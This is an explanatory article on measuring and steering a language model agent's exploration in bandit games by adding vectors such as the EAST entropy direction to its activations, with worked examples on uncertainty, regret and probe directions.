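# Controlling an AI agent's exploration by editing its internal representations of uncertainty

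## Exploration, uncertainty and activations

A language model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results in its prompt. At first it has little information about what each action brings, so it must balance exploring, which means choosing an action to learn about it, with exploiting, which means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far. This is an old problem in decision theory. Researchers have recently tried to shift the balance by finding signals in the model's internal computations that track how unsure it is and changing them while the model runs. They then observe the effects on its choices and stated confidence.

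In the smallest version of the exploration problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Each press gives a noisy score, one button may have a higher average score, and the agent must decide when to stop trying both. This is an example of a bandit task, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, on this task. The model is prompted to collect as many points as possible and to explore enough to be confident which button is better. On each turn it writes a short thought and names a button, and the score is then added to the prompt as a line of text. Each button's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

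How long the agent should keep trying both buttons depends on how far apart their true averages are. Suppose the averages are 95 and 105. After eight presses of each button, the standard error of the difference between the two observed averages is 5 points, so the real gap of 10 stands out fairly well. If the averages are 99 and 101, it takes 200 presses of each button for the gap to stand out as clearly, but the games last only 50 rounds. Choosing the worse button also loses only two points a press on average in that case. An agent that settles early on one of two nearly equal buttons therefore loses little, but it has no grounds for being sure that it chose the better one.

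An agent can explore by repeating the same choice. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game with four buttons, one of which returns red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. Presses earn nothing and only supply evidence about which button is biased, which the player names at the end. By exact calculation, the best way to gather evidence in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the biased one. Several models that reason at length before answering matched or beat people at drawing the right conclusion from the evidence they had, but every model, including GPT-5, chose its presses worse than people did.

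### Four things called uncertainty

Writers on these agents use the word "uncertainty" for at least four quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Next-token uncertainty is the spread of those probabilities. It depends on wording as well as meaning. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the spread can be wide even when the answer is settled. Researchers often use the same probabilities to calculate answer-probability confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer it picks.

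Action entropy measures the spread over actions instead of words:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. For an agent equally likely to press either button, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two actions. For an agent that presses Button 1 with probability 0.95, H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.20. An agent that always presses the same button has an action entropy of zero. The model never outputs π directly, because it writes a whole thought before the action. Rahn and colleagues therefore estimated π by having the model complete the same turn 25 times and counting how often it chose each button.

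Uncertainty about the world is uncertainty about the buttons, such as how likely Button 1 is to score higher on average, given the scores so far. Lin and colleagues separate noise from missing knowledge. Only missing knowledge gives the agent a reason to explore. The 10-point scatter of single presses is noise, and more presses don't reduce it, but they do improve the agent's knowledge of the averages. The standard error of one button's observed average is 10 points after one press, 5 after four and 2 after twenty-five.

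Stated confidence is the certainty that a model reports in words or numbers, whether or not anyone asked for it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models rated their own answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). Stated confidence can far exceed the model's own probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that, on identical questions, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above answer-probability confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

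One short game shows how much these quantities can differ. Rahn and colleagues reprinted a run in which both buttons had the same true average, 100 points. The agent pressed Button 1 for 101.28 points, pressed Button 2 twice for 84.72 and 100.67, and from then on pressed only Button 1. After eight presses it wrote that it was "convinced that Button 1 is the more profitable option". By then Button 1 had averaged 99.8 over six presses and Button 2 92.7 over two, a gap of about 7 points with a standard error of about 8. An observer who knew the standard deviation and began with no opinion would have put the probability that Button 1 was better at about 80%.

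So the stated confidence was high while much uncertainty about the world remained. Action entropy in such games falls quickly as the agent commits to a button. Next-token uncertainty need not fall with it, because the model can word its next thought in many ways that all lead to the same button. In an example run, Rahn and colleagues stopped the thought after each token and let the model finish it 20 times from there. Individual words still affected which button the model chose at round 4, but the wording made no difference by round 17.

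This is also why raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, does so little. A higher temperature flattens the next-token probabilities before the model samples from them. Rahn and colleagues raised it until the model stopped producing readable actions, and action entropy barely changed before that point. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a similar result from other two-button games, where extra sampling noise mainly changed how the behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy in place.

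An agent can also explore while its action entropy is low. For example, an agent that always presses whichever button it has pressed less often explores steadily, but its action entropy is zero on every turn except when the counts are tied. Low action entropy is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped exploring, and high action entropy may reflect only random choices that aren't aimed at learning.

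### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's output probabilities are a poor guide to what it doesn't know, because they mix gaps in its knowledge with noise in the question. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that had more success using a model's internal state. Small predictors that used this state as input could distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

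That internal state has a simple layout. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is the activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early and fairly small model, the list has 1,600 entries. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes updates and adds them on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

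activation after the layer = activation before it + attention update + MLP update

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. Every layer takes the running total, called the residual stream, as input and adds to it. A researcher can also add a vector to the stream, and it will become part of the input to all later layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into next-token probabilities.

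Much of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, likewise see much stronger evidence that some features are linear than that all are. Uncertainty may not be one of the linear features.

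A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover a quantity from a trained model's activations. In the two-button game, they could record the activation at the end of each prompt and train one probe to output the action entropy and another to output the probability that Button 1 is better. The two probes might well pick out different directions. If a probe succeeds on games outside its training data, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract.

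A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without a target quantity, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary commonly has several times as many entries as the activation has numbers. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. The entries are called features, and each tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. A researcher can switch a feature off by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, or strengthen it by adding more. The dictionary is an imperfect inventory of the model's concepts. Barez and colleagues note that 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may rarely or never activate, and that several features can encode the same concept.

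### Steering

Steering changes the activation directly. The researcher picks a layer, takes the activation z that the model computes there, and passes on

z + βu

in its place. The steering vector u is fixed in advance, and the dose β sets how strongly it acts. A negative dose pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they were.

In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by numerical optimisation, with a new search for each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, the method most people now use, which needs no search. For example, it runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", takes the difference between the activations at one layer, and adds a multiple of that difference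 while the model processes a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a vector built from the word "weddings" raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

The difference in activations between two prompts also reflects anything else that distinguishes them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question about a behaviour, once with the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that displays its opposite. They averaged the differences at the letter's position and added the resulting vector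 at every token after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78 at a dose of +1 and lowered it to 0.42 at −1. On the same kind of test, the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer at both doses, from 0.63 to 0.60 at +1 and to 0.56 at −1. A vector named after a behaviour can therefore fail to control it. Larger doses also degraded the model's open-ended writing.

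These contrastive methods need examples that fall into two classes, but an agent's uncertainty comes in degrees. Rahn and colleagues therefore adapted the approach with Entropic Activation Steering (EAST), which weights activations by action entropy.

### Reading a state and showing that the model uses it

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. Similarly, engine noise indicates a car's speed, but muffling the engine does not slow the car.

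A well-known test used Othello-GPT, a network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. Researchers could read the board position from its activations using probes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes this finding from a later one, in which researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The later result is evidence that the predictions depend on the board information.

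The two kinds of evidence often disagree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did. On statements not used for the ranking, removing the shared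 features still flipped more answers than removing the probe-only ones, but the gap was smaller, at about 12% against 8.5%.

Conversely, a probe's failure to decode information from activations doesn't prove that those activations have no effect on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in object-counting vision models, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

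*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's activations often represent its situation more reliably than its behaviour does, so agents call for particular caution. A probe might detect uncertainty in the button-pressing agent's activations even as the agent presses Button 1 for the tenth time. Only an edit can show whether that signal affects the choice. A researcher could strengthen the signal, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the agent goes back to Button 2 or only sounds less sure while pressing Button 1 again.

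## Measuring how the agent explores before any edit

To tell whether an edit sent the agent back to Button 2, a researcher has to know how often the agent goes back without the edit. The work therefore starts with a baseline, in which the unedited model plays a large set of games. The choice of game also matters, because committing early to one option badly hurts performance in some games but not at all in others.

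### The unsteered agent

Rahn and colleagues ran 65 games with Mixtral-8x7B for each of three pairs of true averages: 95 and 105, 99 and 101, and 100 and 100. To choose each move, they reused the 25 completions sampled to estimate action entropy, discarded those that named no valid button, and played one of the remaining choices at random. With this much sampling, a 50-round game took about ten minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and all 195 games took 130 GPU-hours.

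In all three settings, the agent tended to settle on one button after a few rounds and stay with it. With averages of 99 and 101, it often settled on the worse button. With equal averages, it still picked one and kept to it in the great majority of games. Average action entropy fell quickly in every setting, even when neither button was better. DBRX, another open-weight model, also committed early when the averages were equal.

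Rahn and colleagues plotted each game as its own line, and an average over games could have hidden the problem. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* gives an example. Its models chose between two planets 100 times per game, and in one version each planet gave a reward a quarter of the time. At a temperature of 1 and a moderate setting of the other sampling control, DeepSeek chose almost entirely one planet in most games, even though its average across games looked ideal, with half the choices going to each planet. The standard deviation of that share across 200 games was 0.45, and the largest possible value is about 0.5. People had nearly the same average and a standard deviation of 0.18.

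The entropy estimate is also coarse. If the agent would press Button 2 with probability 0.11, then about one time in twenty all 25 completions will be Button 1. The estimate will then be zero, although the true action entropy is 0.35, half the maximum. Over 40 more rounds, such an agent would press Button 2 four or five times. A researcher should therefore treat a single zero as low entropy, not as exactly zero, and rely on averages over many rounds.

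The same kind of sampling can show when in a turn the choice is settled. In the example run where the wording of the thought mattered at round 4 but not at round 17, the round 17 choice was more or less settled by the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. An activation at the end of the prompt could therefore, in principle, predict the round 17 choice almost completely but the round 4 choice only in part, which affects where to look for a signal of uncertainty. This is only one run, though, and with 20 completions per token, each probability has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the sampling could have missed a small influence at round 17.

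Rahn and colleagues ran their temperature test on the equal buttons, and the agent kept committing until its output became unreadable. This commitment doesn't seem to depend on writing out a thought first, because DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 also seldom switched in the planet game, where each answer was a single token and the temperature acted directly on the choice. Gemini-2.5 did switch more. When one planet was clearly better (a 75% chance of gold against 25%), it chose that planet 98% of the time at the strictest setting but 65% at a temperature of 2, and its successful trips fell from 74 to 50 per 100. So a high temperature can make some models switch more often, but here it did so when there was little left to learn.

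### How much exploration a task deserves

The standard error of the difference between two observed averages, after n presses of each button, is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score, 10 points in this game. For the true gap Δ to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

n = 8σ²/Δ²

presses of each button. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the presses, and for equal buttons no number is enough.

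Two standard errors is a standard for confidence, however, and an agent that wants points should often stop sooner. Consider a simple plan: press each button n times, then stay with whichever has the higher observed average for the rest of a 50-round game. Compared with pressing the better button throughout, the plan loses on average

nΔ + (50 − 2n) Δ Φ(−(Δ/σ)√(n/2))

points. The first term is the cost of testing the worse button. In the second, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its value here is the probability that the worse button looks better after the test. The table compares this plan with choosing at random on every round.

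| True averages | Presses of each button for a two-standard-error gap | Loss per round, random choice | Loss over 50 rounds, random choice | Loss if the agent commits after one press of each | Smallest loss under the simple plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 105 | 8 | 5 | 250 | 125 | 73 (5 presses of each) |
| 99 and 101 | 200 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 39 (8 presses of each) |
| 100 and 100 | no number suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

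Action entropy under random choice is ln 2 in all three rows, but the loss ranges from 250 points to zero. Low entropy alone does not reduce the loss either. An agent that picks a button at random and keeps pressing it has an action entropy of zero after its first choice, but it also loses 250 points on average when the buttons' averages are 95 and 105. Action entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its choices, and whether that spread is useful depends on the task.

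The table shows that early commitment wastes fewer points as the buttons' averages get closer. Committing after one press of each button wastes about 52 points more than the best simple plan when the gap is 10, about 5 more when the gap is 2, and none when the buttons are equal. Rahn and colleagues regard early commitment as increasingly irrational as the averages get closer, and would expect a rational agent to explore equal buttons indefinitely. This is right as a judgement about confidence, and the prompt does tell the agent to become fully confident. The equal game is therefore useful for detecting unjustified certainty, but not for showing that an edit improved the agent's decisions. An edit that made the agent choose at random would look like a great success in the equal game, but in the 95/105 game it would lose twice as many points as the early commitment it replaced.

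None of this assumes the agent could work out the best plan itself. Its prompt doesn't include the number of rounds left or how far apart the averages might be. An agent could also do better by adjusting to the scores as they come in than by making any fixed number of test presses.

### Regret, and what to compare it with

The losses in the table are what bandit researchers call regret. If μ* is the true average of the best option and μ(aₜ) that of the option the agent chose on round t, then regret over T rounds is

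R = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Regret is calculated from true averages, so the sum excludes random variation in individual scores. In the two-button game, that variation gives the total score over 50 rounds a standard deviation of 10√50, or about 71 points, so even the average total over 65 games has a standard error of nearly 9 points. A 5-point improvement in the scores would be too small to distinguish from noise.

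Luck still affects regret, since an agent that commits to a button without evidence will sometimes pick the right one and finish with no regret. Averaging this out takes many games. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) explained in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, an early test that set the pattern for much of this work, that both the number of games and their length must be large. More games overcome the randomness of the rewards, and longer games give a good strategy time to outperform a poor one. Cost limited them to 10 or 20 games of 100 rounds, with a gap of 0.2 between success rates. By the formula above, detecting a gap of that size between rates near one half takes about 50 tries of each option, so 100 rounds are barely enough for two options. They also ran models at a temperature of zero, to isolate deliberate exploration from sampling noise. Action entropy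 is necessarily zero at that setting, so researchers who want to measure it have to sample.

A regret figure needs something to stand beside it. The usual comparison is UCB1, a short algorithm that gives each option a score of

observed average + √(2 ln t / n)

on round t, where n is the number of times it has tried that option and rewards lie between 0 and 1, and then picks the highest. The second term is a bonus for ignorance, which shrinks as the option becomes familiar. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, divided regret by its largest possible value, so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 always the worst. With three options labelled by meaningless strings such as "f4tjo5", UCB1 scored 0.15, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also 0.15, and Qwen3-32B 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B scored between 0.29 and 0.47, when random choice would score 0.5.

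When Austin and colleagues named the worst field "Highest" and the best field "Lowest" in a farming version of the task, Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.15 to 0.71, while Gemini's rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive ones, even though the problem's structure was the same. The agent may therefore explore less in the two-button game, where scores are around +100, than it would if scores were around −100.

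The order of the options also matters. In the planet game, the models almost always began with Planet X, and early wins there reinforced the habit. The wording of the goal affects exploration too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told older models such as GPT-4 to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success or "by finding out which arm" has it. Models given the first wording often committed early to a poor option, and the second wording reduced regret. A baseline should use neutral labels, shuffle which one gets the better reward, and use the same prompt with and without the edit.

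### Directed and random exploration

Two agents can have the same regret and action entropy but explore in different ways. In directed exploration, the agent prefers the options it knows least about, while in random exploration it chooses with more noise, regardless of how familiar each option is. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) describes human behaviour as a mixture of the two. The difference matters for steering because an edit might increase directed exploration or might only make the agent's choices noisier.

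In ordinary bandit games, it is hard to tell whether an agent chose a button to gain information or by mistake. An agent tends to avoid a button that scored badly, so the button it knows least about is usually also the one that looks worse. If it goes back to that button, either explanation could be true.

Psychologists address this problem with the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. The player's first four choices between two slot machines follow instructions, so the experimenter controls how much the player knows about each machine. The player then gets either one free choice or six. What the player learns from the first free choice can guide later choices only in the six-choice condition. Researchers analyze only that first choice, because the player has the same evidence in both conditions and only the usefulness of new information differs.

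Directed exploration shows up as a greater tendency to pick the less familiar machine when six choices remain. Random exploration shows up as a greater tendency to pick the worse-looking machine when both are equally familiar. A common way to model the choice when one machine is less familiar is

P(less familiar) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + α)/s))

where d is the observed average of the less familiar machine minus that of the other, α is a bonus for information, measured in points, and s is the amount of noise. Take a case where the less familiar machine looks 8 points worse. An agent with α = 8 and s = 2 will pick it exactly half the time. An agent with no bonus and s = 100 will pick it 48% of the time. Their action entropies are practically identical. Now let the machines look equally good. The first agent picks the less familiar one 98% of the time, and the second still flips a coin. A researcher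 can therefore separate α from s by varying d, and can do so cheaply with a language model, because the four instructed trials can go straight into the prompt as history.

*CogJev* (2026) provides a human benchmark, with people choosing the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when six choices remained than when one did. A lack of change between these conditions can be misleading. Minitaur, one of the models in the study, showed none because it chose the same machine on all 800 trials. The comparison of strategies in models and people found that turning on a model's thinking moved it towards the human mix of directed and random exploration, so a baseline taken with thinking off may be a poor guide to how the same model explores with thinking on.

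The agent's statements about exploring cannot replace these measurements. In the run with equal buttons that Rahn and colleagues reprinted, the agent repeatedly said it would check Button 2 occasionally, but it did not. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared words with actions in another setting. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces, but the strength of their stated intent was almost unrelated to how much they explored.

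### Bad evidence or bad use of it

An agent may stay with the wrong button because it gathered too little evidence or because it misread the evidence it had. Steering its exploration could help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

Guiomar and colleagues separated sampling errors from inference errors in their four-button game by keeping each player's presses and replacing its final answer with the best inference from those presses. The sampling loss is the gap between a perfect player and this hybrid, and the inference loss is the gap between the hybrid and the real player. A perfect player finds the biased button in 67.8% of games, and people found it in about 61%. In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The models had enough thinking time when choosing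 a press. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision.

Another approach removes exploration from the task. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a complete history of scores for five buttons and asked them to name the button with the highest observed average. GPT-5-mini was always right. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did poorly, and did worse when the history was longer or the top two averages were closer. Temperature again had no significant effect. When the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen, and models had to learn that relationship from the history, GPT-5 models without tools did worse than simple linear regression.

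Part of Mixtral-8x7B's commitment to the wrong button in the baseline could be due to poor arithmetic. The model is closer in age to GPT-4 than to GPT-5, and its prompt listed raw scores without running averages. A simple control is to stop the game at intervals, ask the model which button has the higher average so far, and count its commitment as overconfidence only where it answers correctly.

### Exploration in larger environments

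Regret can't be computed for most agents, because they move through files, web pages or rooms, where there is no list of true average rewards. The simplest alternative is coverage, the share of a preset list of places, objects and states that the agent finds. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured coverage in text environments where agents had no task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the list on average, but only 18.8% after further training on completing tasks, so training for success can reduce exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied exploration in the game Little Alchemy 2, where players combine elements to discover new ones.

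Coverage gives an agent credit for wandering even when it should be finishing the job. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a measure that accounts for whether the agent should be exploring or exploiting what it knows. Their agent moves over a grid and sees each cell only when it reaches it. Some cells hold tasks, and some tasks must be done before others. At each step, the researchers identify the cells worth heading for. If no known task is ready, these are the unvisited cells at the edge of the explored area, and the agent should explore. If the final goal is ready, it is the only target, and the agent should exploit. If some other task is ready and unvisited cells remain, the agent can do either.

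A step that brings the agent no nearer to any target is an error. That rule alone would let an agent pace back and forth between targets on opposite sides, always approaching one of them. So Park and colleagues also keep a score of repetition since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n

c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e is the number of passages along the same connection beyond the second, and n is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. The allowance of two comes from a classical result that the best exploration of an unknown network need not use any connection more than twice. When there is more than one target, a step that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

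Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. Part of the link between exploration and success is built into the task, because an agent that never finds the task cells cannot finish. Stronger models also differ from weaker ones in much besides exploration, so experiments within a single model are more informative. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, and a sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. Giving it an organised record of the map and the tasks raised success to 93% and cut its exploration error rate from 0.30 to 0.05, so much of its apparent failure to explore was probably a failure to keep track of where it had been. Any edit to the activations will have to be judged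 against these simpler remedies.

The error rates have a weakness as a baseline because an edit that changes the agent's path also changes their denominators. Each rate is calculated over the steps that called for a particular kind of action, and the path determines how many such steps there are. Researchers should therefore also report success and the number of steps.

### Early commitment in newer models

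Mixtral-8x7B dates from 2023, and how much newer models share its exploration habits depends on the task. Austin and colleagues found that some newer models explore about as well as UCB1 on short lists of options with neutral names. However, their test was easy because the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to identify the best, and because the prompt gave each option's average reward instead of the raw history.

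The planet game was a harder test, with noisy rewards, raw histories and no room to reason. At the strictest sampling setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of games with equal rewards, depending on the model. The researchers fitted a learning model in which the value V of the chosen planet changes by A(r − V) after a reward r. They found low learning rates A, between 0.09 and 0.22, and nearly deterministic choice, which together would turn a lucky first trip into a lasting preference. However, the estimate of determinism is the highest value the fit allowed, and the fit has no term for repetition, so a model that tends to repeat its last answer regardless of reward could produce similar numbers.

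More reasoning does not reliably make a model explore better. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. Given 48 queries, GPT-5-mini reached 77% of the maximum on average with minimal reasoning effort, but only 58% with medium effort. GPT-5 reached 72% with minimal effort. A few lines of code that spread most queries over the whole range and then searched around the best point reached 97%. The researchers designed the low hills to trap hasty searchers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about everyday tasks.

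The next test by JafariRaviz and colleagues is better evidence that commitment was the cause. They split the 48 queries among four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. A single run could make all the same queries, so splitting cannot beat the best possible single run. Yet GPT-5-mini's average rose from 77% to 91% at minimal effort and from 58% to 79% at medium effort. Each fresh start freed the model from its earlier choices. Splitting also helped on the other two tasks, though less consistently.

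The strongest models in these studies all explore well enough to succeed, but they explore differently. On the grid maps of Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time. In the second half of an episode, Claude tended to head straight for the goal over known ground, while Gemini kept stepping into unvisited cells on the way, even where the two routes were equally long. Success rates alone would not reveal this difference, and an edit to either model could change how it explores without changing whether it reaches the goal.

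## Finding a direction that tracks uncertainty

For each turn of the baseline games, the researcher has an estimate of the agent's action entropy and the activations the model computed on the prompt. Steering needs one fixed vector, so the researcher must condense thousands of these pairs into a single direction. The main methods use a difference of means, probe weights, sparse autoencoder features, or EAST's entropy weighting. These methods require different data and can give different directions on the same model.

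### Methods that start from two groups

The simplest method is to sort prompts into a high-uncertainty group and a low-uncertainty group, average the activations in each, and subtract one average from the other. Applying the same method to questions a model answers and questions it declines could give a vector for abstaining. What the vector represents depends on how well the two groups match in other respects. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of almost identical prompts. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One prompt says that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the other says that "the morning van" was. The topic and arithmetic stay the same, and only the ambiguity changes. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) uses a simpler control, taking all questions from one factual dataset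 and sorting them by how much the model's answers varied over 20 samples. This keeps the question format constant, but the questions in the uncertain group may still be about more obscure people and places.

A probe also supplies a direction, because its weights form a vector with one entry for each number in the activation. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked models to list as many animals as they could. Like people, the models name several related animals and then switch to another kind, which the researchers treat as a form of exploration. They took the activation just before each new animal, compressed it to 30 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether a switch would follow. They then converted the regression weights into a direction in the full activation space. In Gemma-2-9B, adding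 this direction at layer 26 raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. In the paper's example of subtraction, the model kept returning to the same few farm animals.

Probe weights and a difference of means usually point in different directions. If both groups have the same covariance matrix C, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

C⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

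where m₁ and m₀ are the group averages. Suppose uncertainty raises two numbers in the activation by 1 each, and the second number also varies ten times as much as the first for unrelated reasons. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the probe weights are proportional to (1, 0.01). The second number is a poor guide to uncertainty, so the probe hardly uses it, although the model's later layers might depend on it heavily. A probe therefore isolates what is easiest to read, which is a reason to be careful about steering with its weights.

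Probes also fit the details of their training task more closely than a difference of means does. Braun and colleagues trained several predictors on activations to tell wrong answers from right ones, then tested them on other sets of questions. They scored each by its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 50% is guessing. Linear and small neural-network probes averaged 75 to 82% on the questions they were trained for and 60 to 69% on the others. A difference of means started lower, at 70 to 77%, but lost only 1 to 4 points on the others. That stability probably matters more than the best fit on one game for an agent that has to explore unfamiliar tasks.

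A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are more active when the model is uncertain. This requires the two groups and a trained autoencoder for the layer. The researcher hopes that each feature isolates one concept, whereas a difference of means would blend many. Results depend on which features the researcher picks. Harshavardhan took pairs of features in Gemma-2-2B whose activity was negatively correlated and steered along the difference between their vectors. This changed 20% of answers on average, only slightly more than the 14% changed by steering along a random direction.

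### The EAST vector

Action entropy is graded, and the prompts in a game are not independent, since each contains all the earlier rounds. Rahn and colleagues designed EAST to handle both problems. They built the vector from 65 games of 50 rounds with equal buttons, or about 3,250 prompts:

u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₜᵏ (zₜᵏ − z̄ᵏ)

Here k is the game number and t is the round. The activation zₜᵏ comes from one layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its thought, and z̄ᵏ is the average activation over all rounds of game k. The action entropy for that prompt, hₜᵏ, is estimated from 25 completions, as in the baseline games. Z is the sum of all the entropies, so the weights hₜᵏ/Z add up to one.

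Take a single game of two rounds with activations of only two numbers. In round 1 the activation is (1, 0) and the agent is evenly split between the buttons, so the entropy is 0.69. In round 2 the activation is (0, 1) and the agent always picks the same button, so the entropy is 0. The game's average activation is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) for round 1 and (−0.5, 0.5) for round 2. Then

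u = [0.69 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0 × (−0.5, 0.5)] / 0.69 = (0.5, −0.5)

Adding u to an activation raises the number that was high while the agent was undecided and lowers the one that was high once it had decided.

Entropies are never negative, so without the subtraction, u would be a weighted average of activations, made up mostly of what all the prompts have in common. If both activations in the example had a third number equal to 10, the vector without subtraction would be (1, 0, 10), and with subtraction it is (0.5, −0.5, 0). Subtracting one average for the whole dataset would also remove the 10, but it would leave differences between games, such as which button the agent happened to favour in the games with higher entropy. In preliminary tests, Rahn and colleagues found that they needed each game's own average to get a working vector. They attribute this to activations becoming more specific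 to a game's events as its history grows.

A short rearrangement shows what the formula measures. Within one game the centred activations add up to zero, so subtracting the game's average entropy h̄ᵏ from every weight changes nothing:

Σₜ hₜᵏ (zₜᵏ − z̄ᵏ) = Σₜ (hₜᵏ − h̄ᵏ)(zₜᵏ − z̄ᵏ) = T · Covₖ(h, z)

T is the number of rounds, and Covₖ(h, z) lists the covariance of entropy with each number in the activation during game k. EAST's direction is therefore the sum of the within-game covariances between entropy and activation. If entropy in a game were always either zero or one fixed positive value, the game's vector would be the mean activation in its undecided rounds minus the mean in its decided rounds, multiplied by the share of decided rounds. In the example, that is half of (1, −1), or (0.5, −0.5) as before.

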